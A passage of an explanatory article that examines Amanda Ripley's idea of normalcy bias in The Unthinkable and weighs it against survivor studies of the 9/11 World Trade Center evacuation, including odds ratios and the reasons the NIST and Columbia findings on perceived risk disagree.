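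According to Penguin Random House's *The Unthinkable* (2024), the new edition "updates all the original research". But the chapter on Zedeño opens with the same text as *Delay*, the first chapter of the 2008 book. It still places the impact eleven floors above her, although the lowest floor the plane struck was twenty floors above her, and still describes firefighters finding people in their offices ten hours after the 1993 bombing.

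In interviews since the revision, Ripley has kept the three stages but changed some of her emphasis. She told McKay (whose interview page was updated in May 2026) that researchers are wrong to constantly play down panic, because it does sometimes happen. In a Big Think video, she says that at the decisive moment people most often "shut down and do nothing at all". This does not describe the towers well, because nearly everyone there who had a way out took it.

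Ripley also gives a more recent example of normalcy bias. One afternoon in Washington she heard a gunshot nearby, and the people around her kept walking and drinking their coffee. One driver had shot another. Ripley went down into the subway to get away but did not shout a warning, because she was unsure whether she was overreacting. Her hesitation is a clearer example of the fear of embarrassment than the passers-by are of normalcy bias, because some of them may not have recognised the sound.

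### Reception and influence

Most reviewers liked the book. City Journal's reviewer, a former Air Force pilot who had survived two crashes, said it contained the first solid thinking he had seen on why some people survive disasters. In a review for Oprah Winfrey's magazine, also titled *The Unthinkable*, Richardson asked whether there was proof that knowing more about disasters helps people cope, and offered as evidence that the book had cheered her up.

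Graeme Wood made the most searching criticism in *Panic Attack* (The New York Sun, 2008). He noted that people in the book forget their safety training in one disaster and are saved by it in the next, and that almost every lesson has a counterexample. He blamed the state of the science more than Ripley, but he thought she should have given more answers after promising to explain who survives and why. The contrast between Chea and Zedeño supports his criticism.

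Ripley's work reached emergency planners as well as general readers. Her page for *The Unthinkable* lists publication in 15 countries and carries praise from Craig Fugate, then director of Florida's Division of Emergency Management. The city of Beaverton, Oregon, put her 2005 article online for its volunteer emergency teams, and Kansas State University made the book its K-State First selection for 2022. These are signs of wide use, but not a measure of how many people learned the term "normalcy bias" from Ripley. Disaster researchers were already using it when she interviewed them.

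Readers have also changed the number of stages. City Journal's reviewer counted only two, denial and deliberation. An instructor at the US National Intelligence University, writing in HSToday, expanded the arc to nine for a course on infrastructure vulnerability: detect, deny, deduce, debate, decide, do, drive, deliver and divulge. He teaches it using Laub's escape from the 62nd floor.

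## Was it normalcy bias? What later survivor studies found

If normalcy bias explains the delay, people who at first took the attack for something minor should have left later than people who saw at once that it was serious. Researchers at Columbia University collected the data needed to test this. A British team and New York City's health department also questioned survivors. The Columbia and British teams both recruited through the health department's registry of people exposed to the attacks, so the three projects are not fully independent, and some survivors may have taken part in more than one.

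### The Columbia survey

Gershon, Magda and colleagues (2011), in *The World Trade Center evacuation study*, analysed questionnaires from 1,444 people who had left the towers that day. The team began with a random sample of badge holders but added volunteers from the registry and the study's website, so nobody can calculate how well this convenience sample represents everyone who was there. Respondents answered 95 questions about two years after the attacks, using a printed timeline of the morning to help them remember when they did things.

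People in both towers took six minutes on average to start leaving, and the slowest took 44. The average North Tower survey respondent noticed something at 8:46, decided to leave at 8:51 and set off at 8:52. In the South Tower each step came a minute later. These times are rounded and were recalled long afterwards, but they suggest that about five of the six minutes passed before people decided to leave, which is when both normalcy bias and milling would act.

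Asked for their first impression, 49 percent said they thought the event was serious and expected to have to evacuate immediately. Another 15 percent thought it was minor and did not consider leaving. Only 18 percent thought their building might collapse. Few people gave work as a reason for being reluctant to leave, with 2 percent fearing for their jobs and 0.5 percent for their pay. The anxiety Ripley describes among temporary staff can therefore explain very little of the delay.

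Gershon and colleagues use odds ratios to report which factors were associated with starting to leave early or late. The odds of leaving early are the number of people who did so divided by the number who did not, and an odds ratio divides one group's odds by another's. Suppose that 50 out of 100 people who did not at first judge the event serious left early, giving odds of 1. With an odds ratio of 3.78, the odds among those who did judge it serious would be 3.78, or about 79 people in 100. That is a large difference, but the paper's phrase "almost four times more likely" overstates it. The last column of this table gives the same conversion for other findings.

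| What the person reported | Start | Odds ratio | Share starting early or late, if half the comparison group did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judged the event serious at first | Earlier | 3.78 | 79% |
| Did two or more delaying activities | Later | 3.10 | 76% |
| Saw fire | Later | 2.01 | 67% |
| Had military, emergency-service or security experience | Later | 1.76 | 64% |
| Belonged to a fire safety team | Later | 1.67 | 63% |
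| Heard an announcement (South Tower) | Later | 1.51 | 60% |
| Saw damage to walls or ceilings | Later | 1.48 | 60% |
| Followed a group | Later | 1.46 | 59% |

Some of these results are weaker evidence about what caused the delay than they seem. As in NIST's model, activities such as packing and telephoning are themselves part of the delay. Hearing the announcement may have been a result of delay rather than a cause. The first announcement came at about 9:00, when the average respondent had been on the way out for several minutes, so people who were slow for other reasons were more likely to be at their desks to hear it.

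Gershon and colleagues found no relationship between how long people took to start evacuating and how long their evacuation then took. Their average evacuation times, 40 minutes for the North Tower and 22 for the South Tower, run from the start of the descent to the street. The finding therefore means that late starters came down at much the same pace as everyone else, but still reached the street later because of the delay.

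*Evacuating Damaged and Destroyed Buildings on 9/11* (Groeger, Stellman and colleagues, 2013) examines what slowed people on the way out, using the registry's records of 5,023 evacuees from the towers and more than 30 nearby buildings. Among people who used only the stairs, each structural barrier, such as smoke or a locked door, raised the odds of taking one to two hours rather than half an hour or less by 60 percent. Each behavioural barrier, such as extreme crowding, raised them by 30 percent. The analysis cannot test for normalcy bias because it covers total evacuation time and does not measure how dangerous people first thought the situation was. Of those who took the stairs, 65 percent in the North Tower and 60 percent in the South Tower reported a lack of communication with officials.

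### How people spent the minutes

The British project HEED (the High-rise Evacuation Evaluation Database) interviewed 271 survivors at length. Galea, Hulse and colleagues (2011) report in *The UK WTC 9/11 evacuation study* that only 9.3 percent of the 3,064 people they invited by letter responded. The interviews are therefore a poor guide to how common any behaviour was. They are much better than a questionnaire at showing what people did and in what order, because each person began by telling the whole story freely.

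In the project's early results, people who looked for information took 1.5 to 2.6 times longer to start evacuating than others (Scientific American, *9/11 survivors describe escapes in bid for safer skyscraper construction*, 2008). Galea and colleagues later estimated how much each task delayed people in the North Tower. Someone who did no tasks first took up to 1.8 minutes to start evacuating. Each attempt to find information added about 1.56 minutes, and each other action, such as collecting a bag or telling a colleague to leave, added about 0.97 minutes.

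The average person made 1.5 attempts to find something out and took 2.5 other actions. Adding 1.56 minutes for each attempt and 0.97 minutes for each other action to a baseline of 1.8 minutes gives about 6.6 minutes, close to the average delay in the Columbia survey. The estimates are rough because they use the longest time each person could have taken, and only 11 people had done nothing first. Still, a few ordinary tasks are enough to fill the whole delay, though it is harder to explain why people chose to do them.

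Erica Kuligowski went back to 245 of the interviews to answer it. In her doctoral dissertation, *Terror Defeated* (Kuligowski, 2011), she sorted survivors by when they first sensed danger:

| First sensed danger | North Tower | South Tower |
|---|---|---|
| Almost at once | 73% | 17% |
| After some time finding out more | 13% | 55% |
| Never, before leaving | 7% | 23% |

The columns do not add up to 100 because some people never mentioned danger either way. The North Tower figure is far above the 41 percent in NIST's survey who at first believed their own lives were at risk, but the samples and measures differ. Kuligowski counted any sense of danger and treats the belief that one is personally in danger as a further step.

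All but 6 of the 124 people from the North Tower and all but 4 of the 121 from the South Tower looked for information before leaving. Forty-four people from the South Tower looked three or more times, compared with 23 from the North Tower.

### The case for normalcy bias

Kuligowski herself uses the term normalcy bias and gives examples that fit it well. A woman on the 61st floor of the South Tower heard a very loud bang and attributed it to an elevator accident, because there had been one some months earlier. Someone on the 60th floor heard that a small plane had hit the other building and thought, "It's an accident; another day in the World Trade Center." Eighteen of the 121 people from the South Tower went straight back to work after the first impact.

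People also mistook the event for something smaller or more familiar. Survivors in both towers who heard that a plane had struck usually pictured a Cessna or a helicopter, since small aircraft often flew near the buildings. Almost everyone in the North Tower sample who had lived through an earthquake at first took the swaying for another one. Ripley describes the same mechanism when she says that the brain matches the present to patterns from the past. An earthquake survivor who expected the worst and the woman who thought of the elevator were both relying on memory, but the earthquake survivor's memory was an alarming one.

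The best statistical evidence for normalcy bias is the Columbia odds ratio of 3.78. Low first estimates of danger were common, and people who made them tended to leave later. HEED provides weak support for the same pattern. In the North Tower, the 30 people who felt at high risk when they decided to leave had taken up to 5.3 minutes on average, and the 13 who felt at low risk had taken up to 6.7. These upper estimates differ by only 1.4 minutes, both groups were small, and the researchers could place people's times only within broad bands.

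### The case against it

People can underestimate a danger without being biased. Many people in the South Tower heard only a muffled boom and saw the lights flicker, which is usually harmless in a New York skyscraper. Those who saw the hole in the North Tower knew that something terrible had happened, but in another building. Until the second plane hit, they were right that their own building was undamaged. Most people who thought a small plane had hit the North Tower had not seen the airliner, and no passenger jet had ever hit the towers before.

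The comparison between the towers also counts against the theory. People in the North Tower were about four times as likely to sense danger at once, so if low estimates of danger caused most of the delay, they should have left far sooner. Yet the Columbia team found the same six-minute average in both towers. NIST's survey did find longer delays in the South Tower, by about half a minute on the lower floors and a little over two minutes on the middle ones. Misjudgement may explain some of that gap, but it cannot explain the five or six minutes that people in the North Tower took anyway. Kuligowski writes that when something goes wrong, people at first tend to assume that all is normal or that they themselves are in no danger. Her figures support this much better for the South Tower than for the North.

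Signs of danger did not reliably speed people up either. In the Columbia survey, those who saw fire, damaged walls or blocked exits started later. Part of the reason must be physical, since debris is slow to climb over. On floors 61 to 90 of the North Tower, where the effects were worst, HEED found that only 8 percent of people left within a minute and only 6 percent took more than eight minutes, both the lowest shares in the building. The impact seems to have delayed people briefly and then made them less willing to linger.

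Training and responsibility also delayed people. Members of fire safety teams and people with military or emergency experience started later, although they should have been among the best at recognising danger. Gershon and colleagues think the fire safety teams were busy guiding others. The interviews support this explanation. Managers and fire wardens described spending 4 to 10 minutes sending people out, and some searched the same floor several times. Other people stayed because someone in authority told them to. On the 25th floor of the North Tower, a boss asked staff to wait for official information. On the 70th floor of the South Tower, a group that had been clearing the floor heard the 9:00 announcement, talked it over and stopped.

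Kuligowski objects to a purely individual account mainly because people worked out together what was happening. They asked neighbours what they had heard, went to the windows in groups and compared guesses. Survivors at first had about eleven explanations, from thunder to a bomb, which narrowed to four as they talked and learned more. On the 36th floor of the South Tower, half a dozen colleagues looked at one another and asked, "shall we leave?" *Theory Building* (Kuligowski, 2012), a conference paper drawn from the dissertation, describes people forming new norms for a situation that the old ones did not fit.

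In her account, people decided to leave when they became convinced that they or those around them were in danger, when someone told them to leave, or when they saw others leaving. Some left with the crowd without ever feeling at risk. Others knew they were in danger but waited, sometimes for up to 15 minutes, until someone told them to go. In the Columbia survey, half the respondents said they had left because someone told them to. Correcting these people's estimates of the danger would not have changed much. Bias could still have shaped the group's discussion, since several people who all expect a normal day can reassure one another.

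In an early statement to NIST, Gershon said that many people delayed or froze without leadership, but in her team's later survey, those who left in a crowd under someone's direction were slower than the rest. This is probably because people who were quick to leave by themselves never needed a leader. Those who followed one were the people still on the floor, and they might have been even slower without the leader. Waiting for colleagues also takes time, regardless of how people judge the danger.

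### Why NIST and Columbia disagree about perceived risk

Averill and colleagues found no direct effect of perceived risk on delay, but Kuligowski and Mileti, using the same data, linked greater perceived risk to longer waits. Gershon and colleagues at Columbia linked it to shorter waits. They nonetheless say that their findings support those of Kuligowski and Mileti, and they list perceived risk among the factors the studies share without mentioning that the two results are opposite.

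The obvious explanation is statistical. NIST's causal model isolates the direct effect of perceived risk by holding information seeking and other actions constant. The Columbia paper lists no such controls for its 3.78, which therefore appears to be a plain comparison of two groups. But this cannot be the whole answer. In the notation of NIST's model, the total effect of perceived risk on delay is

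b₁₆ + b₇b₁₇ + b₁₈(b₁₁ + b₇b₁₂)

where the first term is the direct effect and the rest is the effect through information seeking and actions. In the South Tower the direct effect was close to zero and the indirect effect lengthened the wait. The total therefore still points to a longer delay, the opposite of Columbia's result.

The wording of the questions probably matters more. NIST's interviewers asked whether people had believed that their own or others' lives were in danger. People who chose the Columbia answer judged the event serious and also expected to have to leave immediately. That expectation is close to an intention, and people who intend to leave at once usually do leave sooner. A person could easily believe that lives were in danger, as many in the South Tower did, without concluding that they had to leave.

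Timing may matter too, because the Columbia figure concerns people's first impression. It is therefore less affected by fear that builds up during a long wait, and closer to what normalcy bias is about. Finally, the two teams treated delay differently. NIST modelled minutes, so a few people who knew they were in danger but waited half an hour because they were trapped or had duties could weaken or reverse the association. Columbia's odds ratio only compares faster and slower people, so such cases count no more than any others.

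Both results could be true if the effect of fear depends on how strong it is. In Kuligowski's 2015 model for simulating evacuations, each person is in a "normal", "investigating" or "evacuating" state, depending on perceived risk. Someone who is worried but uncertain investigates, and that takes time. Mild fear could therefore lengthen the delay, while strong fear could shorten it. No survivor study has tested that pattern directly.

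Memory is a problem for all of these studies. People who left quickly may have concluded afterwards that they must have thought the situation serious, and this alone could produce part of the Columbia association. Gershon and colleagues are reassured by interviewees who said the day was "indelibly etched" on their memories. Kuligowski is more cautious. She thinks the extreme nature of the event and careful interviewing reduce the problem, but points out that a confident, detailed and emotional memory can still be wrong, and that everyone interviewed knew the towers had fallen. Some HEED interviews took place four years after the attacks.

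No one measured normalcy bias itself, either. The surveys recorded what survivors remembered noticing and how much danger they remembered sensing, but not how much danger a reasonable observer with the same information would have inferred. The interviews come closer, since a reader can sometimes judge whether a survivor's guess, such as an elevator accident, was sensible, but that is only the reader's opinion of what one survivor recalled. For future fires, Kuligowski suggests checking survivors' memories against security-camera footage, which would show when people left and what they did first, but not what they believed.
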